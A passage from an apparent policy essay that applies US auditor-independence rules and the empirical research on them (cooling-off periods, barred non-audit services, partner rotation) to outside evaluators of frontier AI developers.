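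The share price result doesn't settle much. Shareholders may welcome a finance chief who knows the company well, but they may also welcome one who can win over the auditor. The enforcement figures look stronger, but 0.5% of 193 is a single company, compared with about six at the other group's rate. Companies that hire their auditors also tend to be more profitable and faster growing, so they may have had less to hide. Former auditors may also know how to conceal fraud, so a low rate of detected fraud is only partly reassuring.

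Baber and colleagues measured investors' trust in a company's reported profit by how strongly its share price responded to profit surprises before and after it hired a financial executive. The response weakened after the 62 hires from the company's own auditor, but not after hires from elsewhere. Investors seem to have trusted the accounts less, although tests of the accounts' quality found no real decline. On this evidence, the case for a cooling-off period rests on independence in appearance, and the SEC's 2003 release described the period as a way to reduce a "perceived loss" of independence. The loss of trust was smaller at companies with stronger audit committees, so a cooling-off period may not be the only way to preserve investors' trust.

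Former auditors in ordinary jobs may even make a company's accounts more accurate. *That's What Friends Are For* (Bird, Ho and colleagues, 2015) used the career histories of more than 63,000 accounting employees at large and medium-sized American companies, all of whom had once worked for an accounting firm. It measured the share at each company who had worked for its current auditor. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the company was 5.5 percentage points less likely to misstate its accounts, compared with an average likelihood of 16.7%. The benefit was clearest among junior staff. It faded when a company changed auditors, which makes it less likely that good companies had simply attracted more of their auditor's people.

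At senior level, though, old ties seem to matter after the year is over. Bird and colleagues reviewed the earlier research and found that it mostly associates audit-firm alumni in top finance jobs with worse audits, but that the effect usually disappears in studies limited to hires within a year of leaving the firm. This pattern fits poorly with a rule based on a one-year wait. An experiment reported by CPA Practice Advisor, a trade magazine, suggests why the ties might last. Managers at the four largest audit firms considered an invented accounting dispute, and 76% accepted the client's position if its finance chief was a former colleague, against 44% in the comparison group. The European Union and the United Kingdom make auditors wait two years, but friendships can easily last longer than that.

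There is little evidence that a one-year wait makes audits more accurate. Most of the relevant studies use data from before 2002, when there was no wait to test. They also measure what happens after a client hires an auditor, so they provide very little evidence about auditors who go easy on a client in the hope of a job offer.

### Which jobs at a developer would count

For outside evaluators, the equivalent of the financial statements would be the developer's safety claims: its safety framework, its internal test results and the report it publishes with a new model. The equivalent of an oversight role would be a job with influence over those claims or the people who prepare them.

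| Job at the developer | Would it match the oversight role? |
|---|---|
| Chief executive or director | Yes |
| Head of safety | Yes |
| Head of internal evaluations | Yes, much like a director of financial reporting |
| Engineer who runs the internal tests | Probably not. This is closer to an accounting role, which carries no one-year wait |
| Researcher who trains models | Not usually, unless she also helps to write the safety claims |
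| Salesperson | No |

This list is sensible for dealing with friendships that might weaken a later evaluation, but it is much less useful against the hope of a job. An ambitious auditor may want to become a client's finance chief, but a young evaluator might be happy with an ordinary research post at a developer, which the SEC's definition would let her take the day after her last test. Requiring a wait before every research post would close that gap, but it would also keep people out of much of their own field. It seems better to copy the lesser-known rule and require evaluators to report job talks for any post, leave the project and have a colleague recheck their work.

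Inside knowledge is also a different problem. Some evaluations work only if the developer doesn't know the questions in advance. A researcher who knows them and joins the developer, even in a junior job, could help it train a model to pass, perhaps without meaning to. A cooling-off period would help only if the evaluator changed its tests in the meantime. If the evaluator can immediately replace the tests she knew about, this reason for a wait mostly disappears.

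The SEC's way of counting the cooling-off period would suit the annual audits that Illinois will require, but not tests of individual models. A developer may release several models in a year, so a cooling-off period of one complete evaluation without the departing evaluator could be over in a few weeks. An embedded evaluator may have no natural start date to count from. In both cases, counting twelve months from the person's last day on the work would be simpler.

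Disqualifying the firm also creates a more serious problem, because a developer could get rid of a demanding evaluator by hiring its lead tester as head of safety. A company can do the same to its auditor, but other audit firms have the necessary skills. Where few organisations can do the work, the rule should instead require the developer to wait before giving that person an oversight job. In California, such a rule might meet the same resistance as the one-year bar that legislators dropped from AB 1405.

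### People who have already moved

People move in both directions between AI developers and oversight organizations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the evaluator METR. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, also worked at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier developers. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that had tested an Anthropic model before its release, and joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI.

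These careers show how the SEC's categories would work, though they are not evidence that anyone's judgment was biased. Kelly's new job probably wouldn't match the oversight role, so a rule copied from section 206 would not have delayed her, though some outsiders might have preferred that she wait. Barnes and Brundage could examine OpenAI's current work but not work from their time there.

The evaluators' own voluntary standard, AEF-1, requires them to disclose potential conflicts of interest, according to Brundage and colleagues. This warns readers in time when someone joins an evaluator from a developer. It helps less when someone leaves for a developer, because the job talks may start after the evaluator has published its report.

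### Recent employees as subcontractors

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but they recognise that the field has few technical experts and that a long wait could be "prohibitively restrictive". They suggest that, in that case, a developer's recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a very specific technical remit, while someone else leads it. The auditor should justify any such departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

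This is looser than the SEC's rule in one respect and could be stricter in another. Under that rule, the controller who left her company in June could not return in July to advise on the 2026 audit, however small her task, because the SEC counts technical advisers as part of the audit team. But she could take a full part in auditing the 2027 accounts as soon as that work began, whereas a long cooling-off period might still limit her to a subcontractor's role.

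The proposal works well for people whose main contribution is knowing where to find information. A former engineer could show the evaluator which logs record a training run and explain what a missing entry might mean, and the evaluator could check much of what she said. The proposal works badly when the narrow task decides the result, as it would for a virologist hired only to judge a model's answers. As with shareholdings, the limit should depend on how much the result relies on the person's judgment, as well as on how narrow the task is.

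No subcontractor should assess a safeguard she helped build, even after waiting a year. If she designed a filter in 2026 and the developer still uses it in 2029, she would be reviewing her own work. For this purpose, the SEC's approach of tying the exclusion to the work itself is better than a fixed time limit. Developers often build new models on old ones, so some exclusions could last a long time, but each would cover only part of an evaluation.

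The subcontractor idea also doesn't help people who move from an evaluator to a developer. A wait might make evaluation a less attractive career. Accounting researchers raised this worry about audit firms in 2005, writing of the "chilling effect" of the new cooling-off period. An accountant who has to avoid one client for a year can still work for thousands of other companies, while an AI researcher has only a handful of frontier developers to choose from. That is a good reason to keep the wait short and limit it to jobs with real influence over safety claims.

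## Services an auditor may not sell to its client

If an engineer shouldn't assess a safeguard that she built, the firm she works for probably shouldn't either. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies this reasoning to non-audit services, meaning anything an audit firm sells to its audit client besides the audit. The Act names eight categories that an auditor may not sell, and a ninth covers anything else the PCAOB decides to prohibit. The SEC divides the eight into ten services in paragraph (c)(4) of Rule 2-01.

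### The ten barred services

For five of the ten, the main danger is self-review.

- **Bookkeeping.** An auditor who prepared the accounts would be checking its own entries.
- **Financial information systems.** An auditor who designed the software that adds up a client's sales would have to decide whether the totals were reliable.
- **Valuation.** This includes fairness opinions, which are views on whether the price in a deal such as a merger is fair.
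- **Actuarial services.** An auditor might calculate what the client owes its pensioners, and then find the same figure in the accounts.
- **Internal audit.** An auditor who ran the client's own checks would later rely on them, as Andersen did at Enron.

An auditor may not perform any management function for its client, even temporarily. It also may not do human resources work, such as searching for executives or negotiating their pay, because this too would make it act as management. A firm that recruited the client's finance chief would be reluctant to report that she was bad at the job. If the client asks, the auditor may still interview candidates for finance posts and say whether they are competent.

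The remaining three services involve taking the client's side. An auditor may not act as the client's investment banker or promote its shares, since an unfavourable audit opinion would spoil the sale. It may not do legal work that requires a licence, or give expert opinions to support the client in a lawsuit or an investigation. It may, however, testify about the facts of its own work.

The rule permits the five self-review services if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to audit the results. SEC staff read this exception narrowly. For instance, a firm can't keep a subsidiary's books just because the subsidiary is immaterial, since deciding what is immaterial is part of the audit. The staff also bar a firm that kept a client's books in one year from ever re-auditing that year, even if it has been independent since.

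Selling products to a client can compromise an auditor's independence, as giving advice can. SEC staff let an auditor sell a client software that prepares tax returns if the audit committee approves, but not an add-on that calculates the tax figures for the accounts, even if the client's employees enter those figures themselves. An auditor may not supply templates for the financial statements. It also may not translate a foreign client's filings into English, because a translator has to choose words on management's behalf.

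### Tax advice, approval and partners' pay

Congress left tax advice off the list, and auditors kept selling it. Some of what they sold was embarrassing. In 2003 the board of Sprint, a telephone company, forced out its two top executives over tax shelters they had bought from Ernst & Young, which was also Sprint's auditor. The PCAOB later wrote four rules on tax work and related approvals:

- Rule 3522 stops an auditor from marketing, planning or endorsing a tax deal for an audit client if the deal is confidential or aggressive. A deal is aggressive if the auditor first recommended it, a significant purpose is to avoid tax, and the law is not at least more likely than not to allow it.
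- Rule 3523 stops an auditor from doing tax work for people in financial reporting oversight roles at the client, or for their immediate families. There are exceptions, including one for people who have such a role only because they are directors.
- Rule 3524 makes the auditor describe any permitted tax service and its fee to the audit committee in writing, discuss how it might affect independence, and keep a record of the discussion.
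- Rule 3525 requires a similar description, discussion and record for permitted work on the client's internal controls over financial reporting.

The last two build on the general requirement in paragraph (c)(7) of Rule 2-01 that the audit committee approve every service in advance. The committee can approve each job separately or adopt a policy that describes particular services. SEC staff reject policies that only set a spending limit or approve a broad category such as "tax compliance services". A policy is too vague if a manager has to judge whether a job fits it, because the manager is then making the committee's decision. The rule waives advance approval if nobody recognised the work as a non-audit service at the time, the total is no more than 5% of what the client paid the auditor that year, and the committee approves the work before the audit ends.

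In paragraph (c)(8), the SEC bars firms from paying audit partners for selling other services to their audit client. Firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five public company clients are exempt. The ban removes an incentive to sell from the people who judge the accounts, but a firm can still reward a tax partner outside the audit team for selling tax work to the same client.

### What the fee studies found

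Once the SEC made companies disclose what they paid their auditors, researchers could test whether nonaudit services did any harm. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, compared companies' profits with analysts' forecasts. A manager who is a cent per share short of the forecast can often make up the difference with a generous accounting estimate, if the auditor allows it.

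*The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of 3,074 non-financial companies that disclosed their fees between February and June 2001. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of the earnings forecast and more likely to meet it or beat it by a cent. For a typical company, that second chance was 8% higher in the top quarter of companies, ranked by the non-audit share of fees, than in the bottom quarter. Companies with high non-audit fees also had larger discretionary accruals, but they were no more likely than others to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year. Higher audit fees were associated with less earnings management.

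In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that the company may not survive. Managers fear these warnings, so if fees bought leniency, the companies that paid most should have received fewer of them, other things being equal. They found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees.

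*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined each type of service separately, using detailed fees from 1995 to 2000. It compared companies that had restated their accounts, or admitted that the published figures were wrong, with similar companies that had not. The sample included 382 companies that restated and 443 that didn't, according to a news report, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal audit had no significant link with restatements, although Congress banned auditors from selling either service to their audit clients. Higher fees for tax services were associated with fewer restatements, while higher fees for services that the companies didn't specify were associated with more.

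Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed 124 studies and found no clear evidence that non-audit fees make audits worse. It did find that investors and others tend to trust an audit less when the auditor sells the client other services. Of the 14 studies it lists on qualified and other modified opinions, six found that higher fees were associated with worse auditing, six found no effect, one found a weak improvement, and one had results that varied by service.

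Habib (2012), in *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, statistically pooled the results of earlier studies. Higher non-audit fees were associated with poorer financial reporting, but the correlation was only 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An effect that small could still matter if it came from a few disastrous audits, but we can't tell from an average whether it did.

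### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of leniency. An auditor might let a healthy client report an extra cent of profit, since the estimate is arguable and nobody is likely to sue. The same auditor might refuse to hide that a client is about to fail, because the failure will become public and investors will ask why they weren't warned. Frankel and colleagues and DeFond and colleagues could therefore both be right.

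How fees are measured also matters. Frankel and colleagues mainly used the share of a client's fees that were for non-audit services. Habib points out that the total should matter more if the worry is that an auditor depends on a client's money. A small company that pays $50,000 for its audit and $150,000 for advice has a share of 75%, while Enron's was about 52%, close to the average in Frankel's sample.

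Null results are also hard to interpret. Auditors issue few modified opinions, so a study may miss a real effect, and *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that the usual measures lack the power to detect one. A clean opinion is also correct if the company's accounts are sound, and the auditor's good advice may have made them sound. More recent studies have found some of the harm that DeFond and colleagues did not find. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non-audit fees and audit quality*, linked higher non-audit fees to fewer going-concern opinions around 2002, and Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found a similar pattern in Australia.

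Politics may have helped rebuttals of Frankel's study get published, though that wouldn't make them wrong. Habib quotes a suggestion by Jere Francis, an accounting professor, that the study upset the accounting establishment and that some academics were sympathetic to publishing rebuttals. Francis observed that leading journals rarely print replications or null results, but did on this subject.

Studies of American companies after 2003 are also hard to interpret, because auditors could no longer sell the services that worried Congress most, and the remaining non-audit fees come largely from permitted work such as tax. Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon, in *Is non-audit services a suitable proxy for auditor independence*, ask whether these fees still measure independence. If recent fees look harmless, that may be because the ban is working or because it was never needed.

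### A total ban or a selective one

Audit firms have long argued that providing other services teaches the auditor about the client, an effect researchers call "knowledge spillover". Kinney's result on tax fits this argument, but it may also arise because well-run companies prefer to buy tax advice from their auditor. *Determinants and consequences of auditor-provided tax services*, a review of the international literature, reports that American studies support spillover and that results elsewhere are mixed.

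When spillover from advising a client makes its audit cheaper to perform, the auditor earns more from the audit and has more to lose if the client leaves. Quick and colleagues describe theoretical models in which an auditor becomes better informed and more dependent at the same time. In another model, a client can disguise a bribe by overpaying for consulting, since outsiders cannot easily tell what the consulting was worth.

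Regulators differ on which services to restrict. The United States bans the services on its list and lets audit committees approve the rest. The European Union bans auditors from selling a list of services to clients that are banks, insurers or listed companies, and it caps fees for other non-audit services at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. The European Commission had first proposed barring large audit firms with many such clients from selling non-audit services to anyone. The United Kingdom now limits the non-audit services that auditors may sell to these companies to reports required by law and work closely related to the audit.

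The research gives little support to a total ban as a way to make accounts more accurate, and the results on tax even suggest that one could make some accounts worse. A broad ban looks better as a way to protect public confidence, since the damage to perceptions is the most consistent finding in this literature.

The data don't give much support to a selective ban either, because Kinney and colleagues found no evidence against two of the listed services. But fee studies measure whether auditors who earn more are more lenient, so they are a poor test of self-review, the main objection to half of the listed services.

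### The list applied to AI evaluators

Most of the ten services have a rough equivalent at a frontier developer.

| Auditors may not sell | An AI evaluator's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Writing the safety report that the developer publishes with a model |
| Financial information systems | Building the software that produces the developer's internal test results |
| Valuation and actuarial services | Estimating a level of risk that the developer then publishes as its own |
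| Internal audit | Running the developer's internal tests |
| Management functions | Deciding whether a safeguard is good enough for release |
| Human resources | Recruiting the developer's head of safety |
| Investment banking | Helping the developer to raise money |
| Legal and expert services | Arguing to a court or regulator that the developer's model is safe |

The work in the internal audit row is a normal part of third-party AI assessment. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, divides outside work into three functions. In confirmation, the outsider checks how the developer ran its own tests. In robustness work, the outsider applies different methods or attacks the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider adds expertise or staff to the developer's internal testing, for example by designing a biology test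 that the developer can't design itself.

An organisation that designs such a test and later confirms that the developer's testing was sound is reviewing its own work. The Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims, but that developers may combine the functions, and it doesn't require them to use a different organisation for each. A rule based on section 201 would require this, so an evaluator could supplement or confirm the same set of tests, but not both.

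Brundage and colleagues want "strict boundaries" between checking a developer and consulting for it. Several arrangements that evaluators already have or might enter into show how hard those boundaries are to draw.

### Training material, safety frameworks and joint research

Evaluators know how to write and mark hard tasks, so an obvious product for them to sell to developers is training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. If an evaluator sells tasks that teach a model to refuse help with weapons, and then tests whether the model refuses, it is grading its own product. The test may also be worthless because the model has practised on similar tasks, just as it might be if the developer had hired someone who knew the questions.

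The SEC's distinction between two pieces of tax software is useful here. A training environment that teaches a model to fill in spreadsheets has little to do with a test for weapons knowledge, but one that teaches refusals produces the behaviour being tested. An evaluator should not sell a developer training material or safety data on any risk that it evaluates for that developer. The problem with selling unrelated material is financial. Bespoke training data has no obvious market price, so a developer could easily overpay, and the evaluator could come to earn more from these sales than from testing. A cap like the European one would suit this case better than a longer list of banned services.

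Helping to write a safety framework is a clearer conflict. If SEC staff think that translating a client's filings involves too many decisions on management's behalf, drafting its safety promises certainly does. Illinois will ask auditors whether a developer has "substantially complied", and someone who drafted an unworkable promise has a reason to accept a loose reading of it. That is a problem even if the drafter knows best what the framework means and an auditor who only checks compliance doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The evaluator should be barred from auditing the developer for as long as the developer uses the text that the evaluator wrote. Public comments on a draft should not trigger the bar, because anyone can read them and the developer can ignore them.

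This overlap already exists in the field. When Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, it thanked ARC Evals, now METR, for helping to develop it. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR later reviewed the methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards in Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models. That review did not audit whether Anthropic had kept to the framework, and there is no sign that the earlier help affected it. Still, a rule against auditing a framework the auditor helped develop would probably have excluded METR from such an audit when few others could have done it.

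Joint research is harder to classify because it may not involve a sale. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a paper with OpenAI in 2025 on training models not to scheme, and it has evaluated OpenAI's models before release. Rule 2-01 restricts business relationships between auditor and client, and in 1989 the SEC warned Arthur Andersen that a profit-sharing venture creates a "unity of interest" that impairs independence however well the auditor does the audit. Co-authors share credit rather than profit, but this may also give them a common interest because researchers care a lot about credit.

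A ban on all papers written jointly by evaluators and developers would be too broad. An evaluator that helps write a paper on how to measure deception can still report whatever it measures. But if a joint paper claims that a particular training method reduces deception, its authors have a stake in that method and should not be the only people to judge a model trained with it. For other joint papers, disclosure and the general standard seem sufficient, provided the evaluator can publish results the developer dislikes.

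### Free computing credits

Testing a frontier model costs money even when nobody charges for the evaluation, because each run uses the developer's computers. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has used free model access and computing credits from them.

Auditors receive nothing closely equivalent to the credits a developer gives an evaluator to use its model. SEC staff judge gifts from a client under the general independence standard, considering their nature and frequency. A client's offices and records aren't gifts, because an auditor can't do the audit without them. Credits are likewise a form of access if they pay for running the agreed tests on the developer's model, but they are income if the evaluator can spend them on its own research for the next two years. Refusing credits for the agreed tests would mostly mean fewer tests, and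 Brundage and colleagues already complain of "crushingly low rate limits" on how much evaluators can use a model, and of budgets that are a fraction of the developer's.

A workable rule would let an evaluator accept credits from a developer for the agreed tests and would treat anything more as a fee. The amount would be fixed before testing starts and published afterwards, and it should not depend on the results. Paragraph (c)(5) of Rule 2-01 bans contingent fees for auditors, and a developer that renewed its credits only after favourable reports would in practice be paying one. This would be difficult to prove, which is a reason to agree the terms for several evaluations at once.

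### Where testing ends and consulting begins

Evaluators often find a flaw and then help repair it. This is normal in penetration testing, where a company hires experts to break into its computer systems. Brundage and colleagues, who regard this cooperation as a good model for AI audits, report that the testers recommend targeted fixes, often over several rounds. Anthropic has described a similar process with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. The institutes attacked successive versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and the company rebuilt parts of them in response.

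Financial auditors also find errors, propose corrections and check the accounts again, and this is not regarded as consulting. But an accounting error usually determines its correction. If a company has counted $3 million of next year's sales in this year's accounts, the remedy is to take out $3 million. A weak AI safeguard may have a dozen possible remedies, none certain to work, so an evaluator who recommends one has a stake in its success.

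A filter might block dangerous questions in plain English but let them through when they are written in a simple code. An evaluator is testing the filter when it reports this flaw, shows which codes work and explains how much skill an attacker would need. If it adds that the filter should probably decode messages before checking them, it is giving advice, but the developer still has to decide whether and how to follow it. The evaluator becomes a consultant if it writes the decoder or chooses between two designs for the developer.

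An evaluator should therefore be allowed to advise on a remedy but not to design, build or choose it. California's self-review rule makes roughly the same distinction. An evaluator that only gave advice could test the repaired filter, but it should use attacks it hasn't shown the developer and preferably a tester who had no part in the advice. Otherwise, the test may only confirm that the filter stops the attacks it was built to stop.

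Advice can be so detailed that it amounts to design. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it showed drafts of its risk assessment to outside experts, who recommended changes. An expert who suggested one extra experiment could reasonably assess the final version, but not one whose suggestions had reshaped the whole assessment, even if OpenAI's staff wrote every word.

An evaluator that has built a fix should leave the retest to another organisation. Giving the retest to a separate team in the same organisation would not satisfy Rule 2-01, which treats an audit firm and all its divisions as one, and would add little independence at an evaluator with 40 staff. There should be an exception for emergencies. If an evaluator discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that people are already using, and knows how to fix it, it should help at once, then disclose that it did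 and let someone else confirm that the fix works.

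## Partner rotation and long relationships

An auditor who owns no shares in a client, wants no job there and sells it only the audit may still grow too comfortable with it. After ten years with the same finance director, a partner may accept answers that a new partner would check, and may not want to reopen a question she settled years earlier. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this by requiring partner rotation, which means replacing the individual partners on an audit after a set number of years.

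### Who has to rotate

Section 203 bars a firm from auditing a public company if the lead partner or the reviewing partner has worked on the company's audit in each of the previous five fiscal years. The Act doesn't specify how long they must then stay away, but the SEC set that period in Rule 2-01(c)(6), which also sets a looser limit for other partners.

| Role on the audit | Longest unbroken service | Time off afterwards |
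|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| Reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other partner with more than ten hours on the company's main accounts | 7 years | 2 years |
| Partner who leads the audit of a subsidiary with at least 20% of the group's assets or revenue | 7 years | 2 years |
| Partner whom the team only consults on technical questions | No limit | None |
| Managers and junior staff | No limit | None |

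A partner who leads a company's audits for 2026 to 2030 can't lead or review that company's audits again until the one for 2036. Years spent leading and reviewing count towards the same five-year limit, so a partner who has reviewed a company's audits for three years may lead them for only two more.

Many large audit firms wanted a break shorter than five years. Other commentators warned the SEC that a partner could spend a short break as the client's "relationship partner" and then return to lead the audit. SEC staff have since prevented this by treating relationship partners as audit partners and by not counting as time off any period in which the partner still serves the client, even on tax.

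The staff's other answers show that they think the clock should measure how long the partner has had a relationship with the client. If a partner who has led an audit for three years moves to another firm and the client follows, she has two years left, because she has kept the relationship. But if a new auditor has to re-audit two earlier years along with the current one, the three audits count as one year of service, because the partner has only just met the client.

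A firm with fewer than five public company clients and fewer than ten partners is exempt from partner rotation, as long as the PCAOB reviews each of the affected audits at least every three years. Such a firm might have nobody to rotate in, so the SEC accepts this outside review instead.

### Replacing the whole firm

A new lead partner has no history with the client's managers, but she works for the same firm as her predecessor. The firm still wants next year's fee, and a colleague may have approved any old error she finds. CUHK Business School describes a similar worry in China, where close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors raise doubts about rotation. Changing the firm would deal with both problems, because the new firm would have no past opinions to defend and the old firm would know it would lose the fee whatever it reported.

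In 2002, Congress ordered a study of audit firm rotation instead of requiring it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, surveyed audit firms and large companies and reported in November 2003. It concluded that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the extra cost and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge. It wanted to see how the other reforms worked first. Nearly all the large audit firms told the GAO that a new auditor's first-year costs would be more than 20% higher. The firms had an obvious interest in saying so, but learning how a large company works does take time, which adds to the cost.

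The PCAOB reopened the question of mandatory firm rotation in August 2011 with a concept release, a paper the board uses to gather comments before it proposes any rule. Its inspectors kept finding auditors who had accepted managers' claims on too little evidence, and the board asked whether limiting a firm's tenure would make auditors more sceptical. It received more than 600 comment letters, most of which opposed the idea. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would have forbidden the PCAOB to require firm rotation. The bill never became law, but by early 2014 the board had stopped working on the idea.

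The European Union adopted firm rotation in a 2014 regulation. A firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer for up to ten years and must then wait four years before auditing it again. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. The extension for joint audits implies that a second auditor can partly make up for the first one's long tenure.

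### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

Supporters of rotation expect audits to get worse the longer a partner stays with a client, and to improve when a successor takes a fresh look. Opponents expect the reverse, because a partner learns how the client works and takes that knowledge with her when she leaves.

The best American data come from Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. The PCAOB gave them confidential records of who led each audit and how long the work took. Their sample covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). On average, audit quality did not change over a partner's five years. Companies announced more restatements in the two years after a rotation, which suggests that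 some new partners found old mistakes. But new misstatements were no less common in those years, and accruals did not fall.

The study was probably large enough to find an effect if one existed. An earlier draft, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), calculates that the tests could have detected a change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets for each year of a partner's tenure, or $700,000 a year for a company with $1 billion in assets.

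The result still doesn't show that rotation is useless, because every partner in the sample had to leave within five years and the study has no data on longer tenures. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent complacency, or that American auditors face enough other pressure from regulators, investors and lawsuits. In their draft, they also cite work by Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson on audits of American non-profits, where the law does not require partner rotation. Those results fit the theory that clients gradually win over long-serving partners.

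Audit firms also spend money to prevent rotation from doing harm. Audit hours rise after a new partner takes over, while fees fall, perhaps because the new partner has little bargaining power. Both changes reverse over the following years. At large clients, the incoming partner seems to shadow the outgoing one before the handover. If this extra work is why the average audit doesn't suffer, then rotation does lose useful knowledge, and firms make up for it with extra hours.

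In *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation*, Sharma, Tanyi and Litt found that fees were higher after rotation and auditors took longer to sign their reports. They had to assume that partners changed every five years, because companies did not then publish partners' names. In the PCAOB records, 38% of partner changes came early, so I trust the fee result from those records more. The delays are easier to believe because they are consistent with the extra hours. Huan Kuang and colleagues examined 171 partner changes that companies had explicitly attributed to the five-year limit. They found no improvement afterwards and some sign of more misstatements, but urged caution because misstatements are rare and the sample was small.

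The best evidence that a new partner's fresh look improves audits comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts, which are a much closer measure of an auditor's actual work than accruals are. Auditors made corrections more often in a new partner's first year, and also in the departing partner's last. Since the new partner hasn't started by then, the increase in that last year probably occurs because the departing partner takes more care, knowing that a colleague will soon go through her files.

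The effect of partner rotation seems to depend heavily on local conditions. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a rotation. The gain was largest in provinces where legal institutions were weak and the audit market was not dominated by a few firms. They found no gain where the law was better developed. This may help explain the American results, since rotation has less to add where auditors already fear lawsuits or inspections.

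Hardly anyone can punish a lenient AI evaluator, which makes rotation more attractive. But the field has very few organisations, and rotation had little effect in concentrated audit markets. The Chinese results therefore support trying rotation of individual evaluators, but they are rather weak evidence that it would help much.

### What the clock should count

A five-year limit would still let a lead evaluator judge fifteen models from a developer that releases three a year. Limiting the number of releases instead would let the developer influence how long an evaluator stays, because the developer decides what to release. It could use up a demanding evaluator's term with three minor updates, or keep a friendly one by calling a major change a new version of the old model.

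A release count is also a poor measure of familiarity. Someone who tests four models in her first two months barely knows the developer's staff, just as the auditor who re-audits old accounts barely knows the client. The count is a better guide to how much an evaluator has at stake in her past judgments. After approving five models with the same test, she will find it awkward to admit that the test was poor. It would be simpler to have another person re-examine the test every few releases than to replace the evaluator.

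A limit on consecutive engagements has a different weakness, because the contract defines what counts as an engagement. One contract might cover a week of testing and another three years. People can also skip a small job to reset the count. Rule 2-01 has a milder form of this problem, since as worded it requires the five-year break only for a lead partner who has served the full term.

Calendar years are harder to manipulate. An evaluation organisation could count every year in which a person did substantial work on a developer, under whatever contract, and the total could carry over if she moved to another organisation. Three years seems a reasonable limit for the lead evaluator and for whoever reviews her conclusions. No study favours three over five, but some of what an evaluator knows about a developer's models goes out of date quickly, so replacing her should waste less knowledge than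 replacing an auditor would. Her knowledge of the developer's internal tools and records will last longer, but her successor could learn much of it by shadowing her for a few months.

The lead and the reviewer should leave in different years. Gipper and colleagues found that transitions were more disruptive when several members of the audit team were new to the client.

The break needs to be long enough that partners don't treat it as a temporary absence. China allows partners to return after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that those who return tend to treat their old clients more favourably. Companies were also more likely to get their old partner back if their auditors had made larger corrections just before the two years ended, which suggests that the companies preferred a more lenient auditor.

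Almost every evaluator would qualify for an exemption from rotation like the SEC's small-firm exemption, because there are barely five frontier developers who could be clients. Copying the exemption without the PCAOB's reviews would free nearly the whole field from rotation without any substitute check. A small evaluator that can't spare its only expert on biological risks should at least have an outsider re-examine her work whenever she would have been due to rotate.

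Requiring the whole organisation to rotate makes much less sense at present. A four-year ban could exclude one of the few groups able to do the work, and a developer that disliked its evaluator would only need to wait for the rotation to replace it.

### A second evaluator in parallel

A developer could instead keep its regular evaluator and periodically give a second one the same access. This would preserve the first evaluator's knowledge while adding a fresh perspective. It may also recreate the effect that Lennox and colleagues found in a partner's last year, since the first evaluator would know that someone else was about to repeat its work. Two evaluators who disagreed about the same model in the same month would have to explain why, whereas under rotation, a new auditor may reach a different answer a year later because the company has changed.

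The second evaluator should write down its conclusions before it sees the first one's. Otherwise it may follow a better-known organisation. The developer must not be able to choose which report to publish, and both evaluators need enough time with the model to evaluate it properly.

A second evaluation adds cost, and the people who can do it are in short supply. It takes more computing and more of the developer's staff time, and it gives another group access to sensitive material. The two evaluators may also share blind spots, particularly if they trained in the same place or use the same public tests. Repeating every evaluation would be wasteful, but repeating one every two years, chosen by someone other than the developer, would probably secure much of the benefit.

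### People who work inside the developer

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept, become familiar with a company far faster than auditors do. In the 2017 draft by Gipper and colleagues, the median lead partner spent 293 hours a year on a client between 2012 and 2014, or 1,465 hours over a full five-year term. An embedded evaluator working 40 hours a week would reach that total in about 37 weeks.

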